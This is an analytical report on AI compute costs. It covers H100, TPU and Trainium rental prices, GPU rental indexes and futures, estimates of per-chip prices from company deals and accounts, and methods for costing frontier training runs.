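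The simplest arrangement is on-demand rental, in which the customer pays by the hour until the work is finished. Google charges the on-demand rate to anyone who has not bought a commitment, according to Google Cloud's *GPU pricing*. Spot rental uses spare machines at a lower price, but the provider can shut them down at any time, as Google Cloud's *Consumption options* explains. It suits jobs that can stop and resume.

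A customer who needs many chips on a particular date can reserve them. Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can book reservations of one day to several weeks up to eight weeks ahead, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. The customer pays up front for the whole period. In AWS's example, a customer who reserves four machines for 48 hours and shuts them down an hour early still pays for all 192 machine-hours.

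Google's Dynamic Workload Scheduler rents out GPUs in two ways. With "flex-start", customers wait in a queue until machines are free and pay only for the time they use. With "calendar mode", they get fixed dates and pay for the full period. At the prices in Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*, fixed dates cost 9% more than queuing for an H100, but 40% more for the newer H200 and B200.

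Customers can also commit to renting for one or three years at a lower rate, but they then pay whether or not they use the machines.

All of these prices cover equipment and services besides the chip, its electricity and the building. An eight-H100 machine at CoreWeave comes with 128 virtual processors, about 2 terabytes of memory, 61 terabytes of local storage and free data transfer, though long-term storage costs extra. AWS charges a separate fee for some operating systems. Linux is free, but Red Hat's version adds $1.84 an hour per machine. Technical support beyond the basics usually costs extra at the large clouds. The biggest AI developers often rent bare hardware and run their own software on it, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), so their rates are not for quite the same product.

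### What an H100 costs per hour

In early December 2026, CoreWeave's price for an eight-H100 machine was $64.56 an hour on demand, or $8.07 per chip, and $22.24 on spot, or $2.78 per chip. In August, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a reserved H100 at $5.19 an hour in most US regions and $4.72 in many other countries. Google's September prices were $4.79 for flex-start and $5.20 for calendar mode. AWS planned to revise its prices in October and Google in November, so current prices may differ slightly.

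The on-demand and long-term prices at the two hyperscalers come from third parties. Spheron, which rents out GPUs itself and so has some interest in making AWS look expensive, lists AWS's eight-H100 machine at $55.04 an hour. *Google Compute Engine Machine Type a3-highgpu-8g*, a web page that copies Google's prices, listed Google's at $88.49 an hour in the cheapest region in February 2026. The table converts all prices to dollars per chip-hour.

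| Terms | Google | AWS | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $11.06 | $6.88 | $8.07 |
| Reserved for fixed dates | $5.20 | $5.19 | Not published |
| One-year commitment | $7.67 | $4.82 | Not published |
| Three-year commitment | $4.86 | $3.10 | Not published |
| Spot | $4.45 | Varies | $2.78 |

Google charges more than twice as much for a chip on demand as for the same chip reserved on fixed dates, so few customers with a large job would have reason to pay the on-demand price. Spot prices aren't always low. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at AWS, more than the $12.36 AWS charged for reserved ones in August.

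List prices have also gone up and down over the life of the chip. AWS cut its on-demand price for H100 machines by up to 45% in June 2025, according to its *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). Most changes since then have been increases. AWS charged $31.46 an hour for a reserved eight-H100 machine in Ohio in March 2025 and $41.53 in August 2026, a rise of 32%. A reserved H200 machine went from $34.61 to $39.80 and then to $47.76. CoreWeave's on-demand H100 machine has risen 31% in a year, from the $49.24 listed in CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* in December 2025. Its B200 machine has risen 67%, from $68.80 to $115.04.

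### Google's price for Ironwood

Google only recently began offering TPU v7 to cloud customers at a published hourly price. In August 2026 Redress Compliance, which advises companies on negotiating with software and cloud vendors, reported the price in *Negotiating Google Cloud When GPU and TPU Capacity Is the Scarce Good*. It gave the price in Google's main Iowa region as $12.00 per chip-hour on demand, $8.40 with a one-year commitment and $5.40 with a three-year commitment. Prices in London are 10% higher.

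There is some reason to doubt these figures. A month earlier, Spheron wrote that Google published no price for Ironwood. Google's September page of flex-start and calendar prices lists three older TPUs but not Ironwood, although Redress Compliance gives Ironwood prices for both options. Google Cloud's *SKU Groups* lists Ironwood on demand in cities such as Columbus, London and Phoenix, but without prices.

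The Ironwood prices do fit Google's usual pattern. For both Ironwood and TPU v6e, which costs $2.70 on demand, the one-year and calendar prices are 70% of the on-demand price, the flex-start price is 50%, and the three-year commitment price is 45%. So $12.00 is probably a real list price, though few customers who rent many of the chips are likely to pay it.

### How analysts build a rental index

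An index is meant to reduce all of these prices to one number. Analysts can build an index from advertised prices, surveys or completed rentals.

Advertised prices are the easiest to collect. One series put the median of 36 on-demand H100 rates, listed by 34 providers in mid-October 2026, at $3.53 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A median of listings gives a provider with a few dozen chips the same weight as one with a hundred thousand, and it may include prices that no customer is paying.

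Surveys cover the private contracts that listings miss. Each month SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers what H100s rent for on one-year contracts, and publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against transaction data and deals it helps to arrange. Arranging deals gives SemiAnalysis first-hand knowledge of prices, but it also gives the firm a stake in the market, and the people it surveys have one too.

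Completed rentals are the best evidence of what customers paid, if an index covers enough of them. The transaction index that EconoTimes reported stood at $2.74 on October 16. It covers H100 rentals at neoclouds, gives more weight to larger rentals and adjusts unusually large deviations. The start-up Ornn also bases its index on completed trades. The $3.53 figure is 29% higher than $2.74, but some of the gap comes from the different providers and dates in the two samples.

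Other indexes combine prices from several sources. Silicon Data, a company that sells GPU market data, publishes daily price benchmarks for the H100, A100, B200 and AMD's MI300X. It collects prices from cloud companies, data centers that host other firms' machines, and private rentals, and converts them into standard hourly rates, according to a Chinese-language article by 杨, *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*.

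SemiAnalysis has a second index of this mixed type, which it updates hourly. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average in which each provider contributes at most one price per hour and hyperscalers count more than neoclouds and marketplaces. The calculation rejects implausible jumps and, if a source misses an hour, carries its last price forward for a limited time. For the H100, it also blends in the contract survey gradually, so that a new reading does not move the index suddenly.

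### Two indexes of the same chip in spring 2026

These choices made a large difference in the winter and spring of 2026, when demand for AI chips rose faster than supply. In SemiAnalysis' survey, the price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38%, from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Over the same five months, the firm's composite H100 index fell from $2.84 to $2.80.

| Month | Composite index | One-year contracts | On demand |
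|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–$1.95 | $2.20–$3.00 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–$2.05 | $2.20–$3.00 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | $1.80–$2.35 | Sold out |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–$2.70 | Sold out |

Most of the difference comes from the on-demand column. Providers usually keep an on-demand price fixed for months, so when demand changes, the number of idle machines rises or falls instead of the price. On-demand H100 prices did not change from October to January, and by February no on-demand H100s were left to rent. An average that relies on posted prices can therefore stay flat through a shortage. In March, a new customer could not have rented an H100 at many of the prices used to calculate the $2.80.

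The composite can also move when contract prices barely change. It fell from $3.34 in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.79 in July, about 16%, while the midpoint of the contract range fell only 5%. AWS's price cut took effect that June, and the index gives hyperscalers extra weight, so that cut probably accounts for much of the drop.

The contract survey is the better guide to the cost of large AI projects, because most rental volume is on contracts of six months or longer. But its published range is wide, and its rates assume that the customer prepays 25%. At an interest rate of 10%, prepaying that much adds about 1% to the real price of a one-year contract and about 6% to that of a five-year contract.

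According to SemiAnalysis' public figures, one-year contracts cost $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026, with a midpoint of $2.40. Other types of prices show no sign of having fallen since then. The transaction index was 4.6% higher in mid-October than 30 days earlier, and CoreWeave's December list prices are well above those of a year ago.

### Futures on the price of compute

Exchanges now want to let investors trade on these indexes. Major exchanges are pairing up with competing index providers (Wong and Graham 2026, *The GPU compute index race begins*). CME, the Chicago exchange operator, and Silicon Data planned to launch futures on H100 and B200 rents on October 5, 2026, subject to regulators' approval (Dina 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). Later that month, Injective launched a tradable index of rents for five Nvidia chips (Bulusu 2026, *Injective launches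 ‘Super Intelligence Compute Index’ tracking GPU rentals*).

A future lets a buyer fix a price in advance. Suppose a developer will need H100s in a year and buys futures at $2.50 per chip-hour. If the index is at $3.00 when the contract ends, the developer receives 50 cents for each hour, which makes up for the higher rent. A cloud company that fears falling rents can sell the futures.

Futures protect developers from price increases only to the extent that the index tracks the prices they pay. From October 2025 to March 2026, a future tied to SemiAnalysis' composite would have paid a buyer nothing, while a developer renewing a one-year contract would have paid 65 cents an hour more. CME's contracts use Silicon Data's index, and their usefulness to large developers depends on how closely that index follows private contract prices.

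Futures could still give analysts a price they lack, which is what traders expect compute to cost in a year or two. Silicon Data already publishes forward prices for up to 36 months ahead. Oil futures can't rise far above today's price, because traders would buy oil, store it and deliver it later. Traders can't do this with chip-hours, so storage doesn't tie next year's rent to today's. The futures price can therefore reflect expectations about supply and demand, provided enough people trade the contracts.

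### From purchase price to rent

The owner of a chip has to recover its price with interest, plus the cost of running it, from the hours it sells. If the owner pays a price P and wants it back in n equal yearly payments of A at an interest rate r, then

P = A/(1+r) + A/(1+r)² + … + A/(1+r)ⁿ

Adding up the series and solving for A gives

A = P × r ÷ (1 − (1+r)⁻ⁿ)

The fraction that multiplies P is the capital recovery factor. At 10% interest over five years it is 0.264, so the owner needs 26.4 cents a year for every dollar spent on the hardware. Without interest it would be 20 cents. The rent that just covers the owner's costs is then

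hourly rent = (purchase price × capital recovery factor + yearly running cost) ÷ hours sold

Suppose an H100 costs $35,000 including its share of the server, runs for five years, costs $3,000 a year in electricity, space and staff, and is rented 80% of the time. The yearly payment on the purchase price is $9,233, which brings the total yearly cost to $12,233. The owner sells 7,008 hours a year, so the rent comes to about $1.75 an hour.

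This is very close to the $1.70 that one-year contracts cost in October 2025 and far below CoreWeave's on-demand price of $8.07. At the on-demand price, the owner in this example would cover its costs even if the chip were rented only 17% of the time. On-demand customers pay partly for idle machines kept ready for use, so an analyst can infer little about the cost of the chip from an on-demand price without also knowing how often the chip is in use.

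### From rent back to purchase price

Turning the formula around gives the price that a rent implies:

purchase price = (hourly rent × hours sold − yearly running cost) ÷ capital recovery factor

Under the same assumptions, the October 2025 rent of $1.70 implies a price of about $34,000, and the March 2026 rent of $2.35 implies about $51,000. The implied price rose by half in five months, faster than the rent, because the running cost stayed the same and the whole increase went to the owner. The March price is nearly 50% more than the $35,000 that the chip and its share of a server cost new in the example, even though the H100 was more than three years old by then.

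H100 rents rose in those months because demand grew, not because the chip had become better or more expensive to make. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to AI agents, image and video generation and freely available models, and reports that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some owners renewed contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. Rents therefore reflect scarcity as well as cost, and in a shortage, scarcity can account for most of a change in rent.

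Higher costs did play some part. Memory prices rose several-fold over the year to early 2026, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. An H100 already installed needed no new memory, but its owner could charge more because a new server had become more expensive.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Purchase price implied by $2.35 an hour |
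|---|---|
| As in the example | $51,000 |
| Chip lasts three years | $33,000 |
| Chip lasts six years | $59,000 |
| In use 60% of the time | $35,000 |
| In use all the time | $67,000 |
| 15% interest | $45,000 |

An analyst who didn't know the price of an H100 could defend almost any figure in this range. The formula also assumes that the rent stays at $2.35 for five years, but a one-year contract sets the rent only for the first. If the owner gets $2.35 in the first year, rents averaging about $1.55 after that would be enough to recover the $35,000. So the March rent is consistent with the original price as long as the shortage ends and rents fall.

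### What the lists leave out

Negotiated discounts can be large. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, says CoreWeave's discounts reach 60%, which would lower its on-demand H100 price from $8.07 to about $3.23. Redress Compliance says customers who spend more than about $1 million a year with Google should get 40% to 50% off accelerators. It sells negotiating advice, so it has a motive to make big discounts look achievable, but Google notes that its published prices exclude negotiated discounts. Discounts on the largest deals are much bigger. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic pays about $1.60 an hour for Ironwood, or 13% of the list price.

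Much rented capacity has no published price. CoreWeave lists no price for its newest system, the GB300 rack, and asks customers to contact its sales staff. AI developers buy most of their rented capacity on contracts of four or five years, often for 24,000 chips or more per contract. Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud said that five-year commitments make up most of the value of its infrastructure contracts (Haranas, 2026, in *Google Cloud CEO*), but published prices cover commitments of one or three years. Sometimes a hyperscaler rents capacity from a neocloud and resells it to an AI developer, so the same chips have two private prices.

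Rent is an even worse guide to cost for in-house chips, because no competitor sells the same chip. AWS charges $2.24 an hour for a reserved Trainium2. With the assumptions of the H100 example, that rent implies a purchase price of $48,000, twelve times the $4,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates Amazon pays for the chip alone. Ironwood's three-year rate of $5.40 an hour implies $132,000, or $87,000 if the chip is worthless after three years, but Anthropic agreed to pay about $25,000 per chip in finished racks. AWS and Google can base these rents on what customers would otherwise pay for an Nvidia chip, and list prices also leave room for discounts.

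Kurian's remarks to investors are consistent with this. He said that Google's AI servers earn back their cost in less than two years, and that its own chips do so in half the time GPUs take. He didn't explain how Google calculates this. If the claim is roughly right, a dollar spent on TPUs brings in about twice as much each year as a dollar spent on GPUs. An analyst who estimated a TPU's cost from its rent, using the ratio of rent to price for Nvidia chips, would then overestimate it by a factor of about two.

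Some in-house chips have no published rental price. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both eighth-generation TPUs as "coming soon". Redress Compliance reports that Pichai told investors Google allocates capacity to its own frontier AI work first, so the newest chips can be training Google's models well before outside customers see a price.

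## What do contracts and company accounts reveal about private prices?

Providers don't publish the prices of the largest compute deals, but companies announce the deals and have to report their effects to investors. If an analyst knows the value of a deal and the number of chips, simple division gives a price:

price per chip = deal value ÷ number of chips

price per chip-hour = price per chip ÷ hours in the contract

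The difficulty is finding a value and a chip count that describe the same deal, because companies rarely disclose both.

### Anthropic's TPU deals of 2025

Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) announced a plan to use up to one million TPUs. Anthropic valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars" and expected it to bring "well over a gigawatt" of capacity online in 2026. The announcement gave no price per chip and didn't mention buying any chips outright. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 TPU v7 chips from Broadcom and rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud.

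The estimate of $25,000 per bought chip is only 3% above the $24,200 built up from the parts, but some of that agreement is probably luck, because each figure includes a cost that the other leaves out and the two costs are about the same size. The $25,000 also comes from dividing two round numbers, $10 billion and 400,000 chips. If Anthropic paid between $9.5 billion and $10.5 billion for between 350,000 and 450,000 chips, the price could be from $21,000 to $30,000 per chip.

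Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has since confirmed a larger total, saying that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of Ironwood racks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic places $21 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom*. The total came without a chip count. It probably includes later orders, because Patel and colleagues describe the 400,000 chips as a first phase. Dividing $21 billion by 400,000 would give $52,500 per chip, more than twice the SemiAnalysis figure. At $25,000 each, it would buy 840,000 chips.

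Patel and colleagues estimated a contract value of $42 billion for the 600,000 rented chips, or $70,000 per chip. Over five years (43,800 hours), the rent would be $1.60 per chip-hour. They also give $1.60 as Anthropic's hourly cost. They probably calculated the contract value from the hourly cost or vice versa, so the match doesn't confirm either figure.

Google's accounts are a better check. Google (2025) reported that its cloud backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfill, grew 46% in the third quarter of 2025 to $155 billion. Patel and colleagues attribute most of that rise, about $49 billion, to Anthropic. If the whole $49 billion were for Anthropic's 600,000 chips, the price would be about $82,000 per chip, or $1.86 an hour over five years. The price could be higher, because the backlog shrinks as Google delivers services, so the new contracts signed that quarter must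 have been worth more than $49 billion. The attribution also assumes that Anthropic had signed by September 30, three weeks before it announced the deal.

### Contract length and start date

The $1.60 depends on a contract length that neither company has disclosed. With the same $70,000 per chip, other lengths give quite different rents.

| Contract length | Hours | Rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
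| 3 years | 26,280 | $2.66 |
| 4 years | 35,040 | $2.00 |
| 5 years | 43,800 | $1.60 |
| 6 years | 52,560 | $1.33 |

The start date can matter as much. Anthropic expected the capacity to arrive during 2026, so some chips may have entered service more than a year after the announcement. If the $42 billion covers use until a fixed date five years after signing, later delivery raises the rent. The rent is $1.78 if Google delivers the chips evenly over the first year, because the average chip is then in use for four and a half years. It is $2.00 if they all enter service a year after signing. If each chip's five years instead begin on the day it enters service, the rent stays at $1.60 however late it arrives.

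At $1.60 an hour, Anthropic pays about $14,000 a year for each chip it rents. With the running cost and interest rate from the H100 example ($3,000 a year and 10%), that rent would pay for hardware costing about $42,000, compared with the $25,000 Anthropic pays for a chip it buys. The $17,000 difference has to cover the network between racks and Google's profit, and it would be smaller if a TPU costs more than $3,000 a year to run. The rental and purchase price estimates are therefore consistent, but both come from SemiAnalysis. Ibarra and colleagues, who repeated the split between bought and rented chips in September 2026, were also writing for SemiAnalysis.

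### Backlog and cloud revenue

Backlog is useful because it includes deals years before the customer pays. Alphabet (2026) reported a backlog of $519.5 billion at the end of June, nearly all of it for Google Cloud. The figure excludes contracts that the customer can cancel. Alphabet expects to receive just over half within two years. If the revenue came in evenly, it would receive the whole backlog in a little under four years, which fits with contracts of four or five years that are already partly complete.

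Working out the price of one chip from the backlog is much harder. The total includes software and office subscriptions as well as TPUs and GPUs, and Alphabet doesn't list its customers. Alphabet also began counting contracts of a year or less in the first quarter of 2026, when the backlog nearly doubled to more than $460 billion (*2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026). By the end of September the total was $567.7 billion. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), this includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

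Cloud revenue doesn't reveal private prices either. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas, but that total combines chip rentals, TPU systems sold outright and everything else it sells. Google didn't say how many chip-hours it rented out or how many systems it sold. Alphabet also reports the cost of the TPU systems it sells in the same category as the cost of its Pixel phones, so costs are hard to separate too.

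### Capital spending and depreciation

Alphabet's capital spending, which goes to long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers, was $35.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers, according to MarketBeat. That is roughly $21 billion for TPUs, Nvidia chips and ordinary servers combined, and Alphabet doesn't break it down further.

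The spending also comes well before the chips are in use. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's technical infrastructure in service grew by $43.5 billion, while the assets it had paid for or ordered into construction but not yet put to use grew by $44.2 billion. Dividing a quarter's spending by the number of chips that entered service that quarter would therefore overstate the price. Alphabet's future purchase commitments, mostly for long-term hardware supplies, are even further ahead of use, and rose from $707 billion in June to $924 billion in September.

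Depreciation is how a company spreads the cost of an asset over the years it expects to use it. If the owner of a $25,000 chip expects it to last five years, it records a cost of $5,000 a year, or 57 cents an hour. For the same chip, the cost is 71 cents an hour with a four-year life and 48 cents with a six-year life. Alphabet lists the useful lives of its equipment among the estimates in its accounts, so its depreciation costs partly reflect management's judgment.

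An analyst can learn more from depreciation about how long the owner expects its hardware to last than about what it paid. Patel and colleagues put the useful life of a GPU cluster at four to five years. Alphabet's quarterly accounts can't be used to test that estimate, because they combine accumulated depreciation on servers, data centers and offices in one figure of $105.9 billion.

### Deals quoted in gigawatts

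Companies increasingly describe their deals in terms of electric power. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity from 2027, without giving a dollar value. Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom, according to Broadcom's regulatory filing, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces. This is in addition to the gigawatt due in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

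Converting gigawatts into chips requires assuming how much power each chip uses, including its share of the server, network and cooling. Anthropic's figures of a million TPUs and "well over a gigawatt" work out to more than 1 kilowatt per chip, so 1.2 kilowatts is a reasonable guess for TPU v7. A price of $1 billion per gigawatt is $1,000 per kilowatt, which can be multiplied by the power per chip to get a price per chip.

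The gigawatt due in 2026 is the best case for trying this calculation. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would receive $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026, according to DIGIT, which also quotes Tan on reaching 1 gigawatt of TPU compute that year. If the $21 billion pays for the whole gigawatt, each kilowatt costs $21,000, and each chip costs about $25,200 at 1.2 kilowatts per chip. This is again very close to $25,000, but each chip would cost $21,000 at 1 kilowatt and $29,400 at 1.4 kilowatts. The gigawatt may also include chips that Anthropic rents from Google, in which case the chips it buys cost more than these estimates.

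Amazon's 2026 deal with Anthropic has both a dollar value and a number of gigawatts. InterCapital lists it as more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts, based on Amazon's Trainium chips. A price per chip requires four assumptions:

- Anthropic spends exactly $100 billion.
- Amazon supplies all 5 gigawatts for the full ten years.
- The gigawatts include all the power that the data centers draw.
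- Each chip accounts for 1.2 kilowatts, as with the TPU.

Five gigawatts would then run about 4.2 million chips. Anthropic would pay $24,000 per chip over ten years, or 27 cents per chip-hour. AWS charges $2.24 an hour for a reserved Trainium2, eight times as much, and even a very large customer is unlikely to get a discount of 88%.

The result is so low mainly because "more than $100 billion" is a minimum and "up to 5 gigawatts" is a maximum. Amazon will also need several years to build up the capacity. If capacity averages 2 gigawatts over the decade, the price is 68 cents, or $1.37 if Anthropic also spends $200 billion. The announced figures are therefore weak evidence for any particular price.

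Anthropic's deal with SpaceX produces an error in the opposite direction. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centers, and puts that capacity at about 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs. That works out to $7.78 per GPU-hour, more than three times the price of a one-year H100 contract in April. The payments probably cover more hardware than those GPUs. Martin Cid Magazine points out that a contract for capacity arriving over the next two years could still be reported as $1.25 billion a month.

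Either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. The payments could total about $45 billion, but at any given time Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion. Alphabet leaves cancellable contracts out of its backlog, so a deal on these terms would add little or nothing to it.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Even an accurate deal price may not be what another customer would pay. Patel and colleagues expected Google to give Anthropic "sweetheart pricing" because Anthropic orders so many chips and advises Google on its hardware and software. Their $1.60 figure is at the lower end of the outside prices they had heard.

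Google also owns part of Anthropic. According to Patel and colleagues, it invested early and accepted a 15% ownership cap and no voting rights to expand the use of TPUs outside Google. Amazon has invested about $8 billion since 2023, and by April 2026 its stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026). That month Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reaches milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

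These investments make the compute cheaper only to the extent that the investor overpays for its shares. For example, Amazon might invest $25 billion in Anthropic while Anthropic spends $100 billion on Amazon's compute. If Amazon pays the same price per share as other investors, Anthropic has given up shares worth $25 billion, so the compute still costs $100 billion.

Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia prefers investing in its customers to cutting prices, because price cuts would reduce its profit margin and alarm its shareholders. They estimate that this saved OpenAI about 30% on its Nvidia hardware before it had used any TPUs. The estimate seems to count Nvidia's investment as a discount, so it overstates the saving if the shares are worth what Nvidia paid. But if Nvidia overpays for the shares at all, the reported price of its GPUs is higher than what the customer effectively pays.

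A stake in a customer also gives the supplier a reason to charge less, since a discount makes the customer more valuable. For 600,000 chips, each 10-cent cut in the hourly rent per chip costs Google about $2.6 billion over five years. Alphabet recorded a $99 billion gain on its investments in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Fortune (2026). Google could therefore afford such a discount, but the gain is not evidence that it lowered its prices to support Anthropic's valuation.

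### Guarantees and internal prices

Suppliers can also help a customer by taking on some of its risk. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, a neocloud that installs and maintains Anthropic's TPUs, stops paying. This makes it cheaper to borrow money for the chips. A $25,000 chip financed over five years costs about $6,600 a year at 10% interest and about $6,100 at 7%, which is 8% less for the same purchase price. Alphabet's guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment came to $98.5 billion by September 2026.

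These arrangements can also involve both a sale and a rental of the same chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging. A company set up for the purpose would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom would protect some of the lenders if the chips lost too much of their value. Broadcom would record a sale, while Anthropic would pay rent that depends partly on the interest rate and Broadcom's guarantee.

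The price that a company charges its own AI lab is even less informative. Alphabet would spend the same amount whether Google charged its researchers its estimated internal cost of $1.03 per chip-hour, the $1.60 that Anthropic seems to pay or the $12 list price. Alphabet divides the cost of its computing infrastructure among its businesses mostly according to usage, headcount or revenue. It reports some of the cost of developing its general AI models outside those businesses, together with philanthropy and corporate overhead. This category lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of that was compute.

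### Testing price models against the accounts

Company accounts are still the best check on price models, because a company faces legal penalties for misreporting its spending and its figures don't depend on the same suppliers and rumors that analysts rely on. They are most useful for ruling out prices that would imply totals inconsistent with the company's reported spending.

Alphabet's accounts, for example, suggest that a TPU costs Google less than the $40,000 implied by a comparison with Nvidia's racks. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. At $40,000 each, they would cost $32 billion. Alphabet's capital spending was $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and if about 60% of that again went to servers, the company spent only about $27 billion on them. At $19,700 per chip, including its share of the server,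 the TPUs would cost $15.8 billion, leaving around $11 billion for Nvidia chips and ordinary servers, which is plausible.

This check is rough. Broadcom's quarter ended about a month after Alphabet's, and newer TPUs may cost more than Ironwood. Some of the chips went directly to Anthropic, and those that Google bought to resell count as inventory, not capital spending. But even if Google kept only 600,000 of the chips, a price of $40,000 each would leave just $3 billion for all its other servers. Google almost certainly pays much less than $40,000 per chip.

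The accounts can't settle smaller disagreements, such as the one over Broadcom's margin. If Google pays $8,000 for the chip alone instead of $12,000, the same 800,000 TPUs with their servers would cost $10.5 billion, which also fits easily within the $27 billion. Alphabet may soon provide slightly better data, because a new US accounting rule will require it to break down some expenses in more detail, starting with its annual accounts for 2027.

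## How much does the chosen price change the estimated cost of a training run?

Developers rarely say what a training run cost, so outsiders estimate it by multiplying the chip-hours used by a price per chip-hour. The choice of price can affect the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. For a hypothetical run of 50 million chip-hours on TPU v7, the prices already discussed give costs from about $45 million to $600 million.

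### Charging a run for the value its chips lose

The standard method comes from Cottier and colleagues, who estimated the cost of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. When released, each was among the ten models that had used the most compute. To price the hardware, they collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of chip.

They start from the acquisition cost per chip, including its share of the server and the network. They then assume that a chip loses value because newer ones offer more performance per dollar. They set this loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the same rate they used to adjust TPU prices for release date. At that rate a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two.

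value at start of training = acquisition cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

amortized cost = value at start of training × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. The formula approximates a curve with a straight line, so for a run that lasted a full year, it would give 32% as the share of the chips' value used up, when the exact figure is 28%. Cottier and colleagues accept this small error because they can estimate chip-hours more often than they can find both the number of chips and the length of the run.

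GPT-4 shows how the formula works. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022. Suppose the run took three months on A100s, which had been available for a little under two years when it began. By then the chips had lost about 43% of their value, and during the run they lost another 8% of what remained, or 4.6% of the original price. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, and 4.6% of that is $37 million. Adding electricity brings the total close to their published estimate of $40 million.

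The two GPT-4 figures differ by a factor of 20, and both are correct because they measure different things. Someone had to spend the $800 million acquisition cost before training could start, so that figure matters for judging who can afford to compete. The $40 million amortized cost is the part of that spending that GPT-4 used up. Comparing one model's acquisition cost with another's amortized cost would be a much worse mistake than using a slightly wrong chip price.

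To the hardware cost they add electricity:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × share of rated power drawn × data center overhead × chip-hours

"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" attributes an average of 44% of a training run's estimated cost to chips, 29% to the rest of the server, 17% to the network between servers and 9% to energy. When the analyst knows only the price of the chip, as with TPUs, the server and network costs are multiples of it, so a 20% error in the chip price changes the total by about 18%. The energy estimate is based on GPUs drawing 75% of their rated power on average and TPUs 43%, with cooling and power distribution adding 10% at hyperscalers and 25% elsewhere.

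### Charging rent instead

Cottier and colleagues also priced the same models as if their developers had rented all the hardware, by multiplying chip-hours by a cloud price. For each model, they looked for a price for the right chip, around the right date, from the provider its developer most likely used. By default they took the list price for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they had requested from cloud companies were well below the published prices and the three-year rate seemed closest to what a developer would be offered.

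On average, the rental estimates were about twice as high as the amortized ones. Rent also covers the provider's other costs and its profit, which the amortized cost leaves out. Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortized cost for frontier models, whose developers usually own their hardware or rent it on private terms.

The choice between the two methods affects the cost trend much less than it affects individual estimates. If rent is always about double the amortized cost, using rental prices raises every model's estimated cost by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

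| Pricing method | Number of models | Growth in cost per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
| The same, without TPU-trained models | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× |
| Cloud rent | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |
| Hardware acquisition | 40 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× |

### Why imputed chips change the growth rate

Google trained 19 of the 41 models on its own chips, called TPUs, so their estimated costs rest on an imputed price. Excluding these models raises the growth rate from 2.4× to about 3× a year, a difference Cottier and colleagues found to be statistically significant. Over eight years, costs grow about 1,100-fold at 2.4× and about 6,600-fold at 3×.

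If the imputed price were wrong by the same factor for every TPU, the estimated costs of all 19 models would rise or fall together. This would hardly affect the growth rate unless most of the models came from one end of the period. An error that changes from one generation to the next affects the trend directly, and there is reason to suspect one here. The imputed cost of a TPU stays near $5,000 from the first generation to the fourth, while the price of Nvidia's flagship rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $15,000 in 2020 and $34,000 in 2022. On these figures, a TPU cost about as much as a GPU in 2016 but only a third as much in 2020. Later TPU-trained models therefore look cheap compared with those trained on GPUs, which lowers the growth rate estimated from both groups together.

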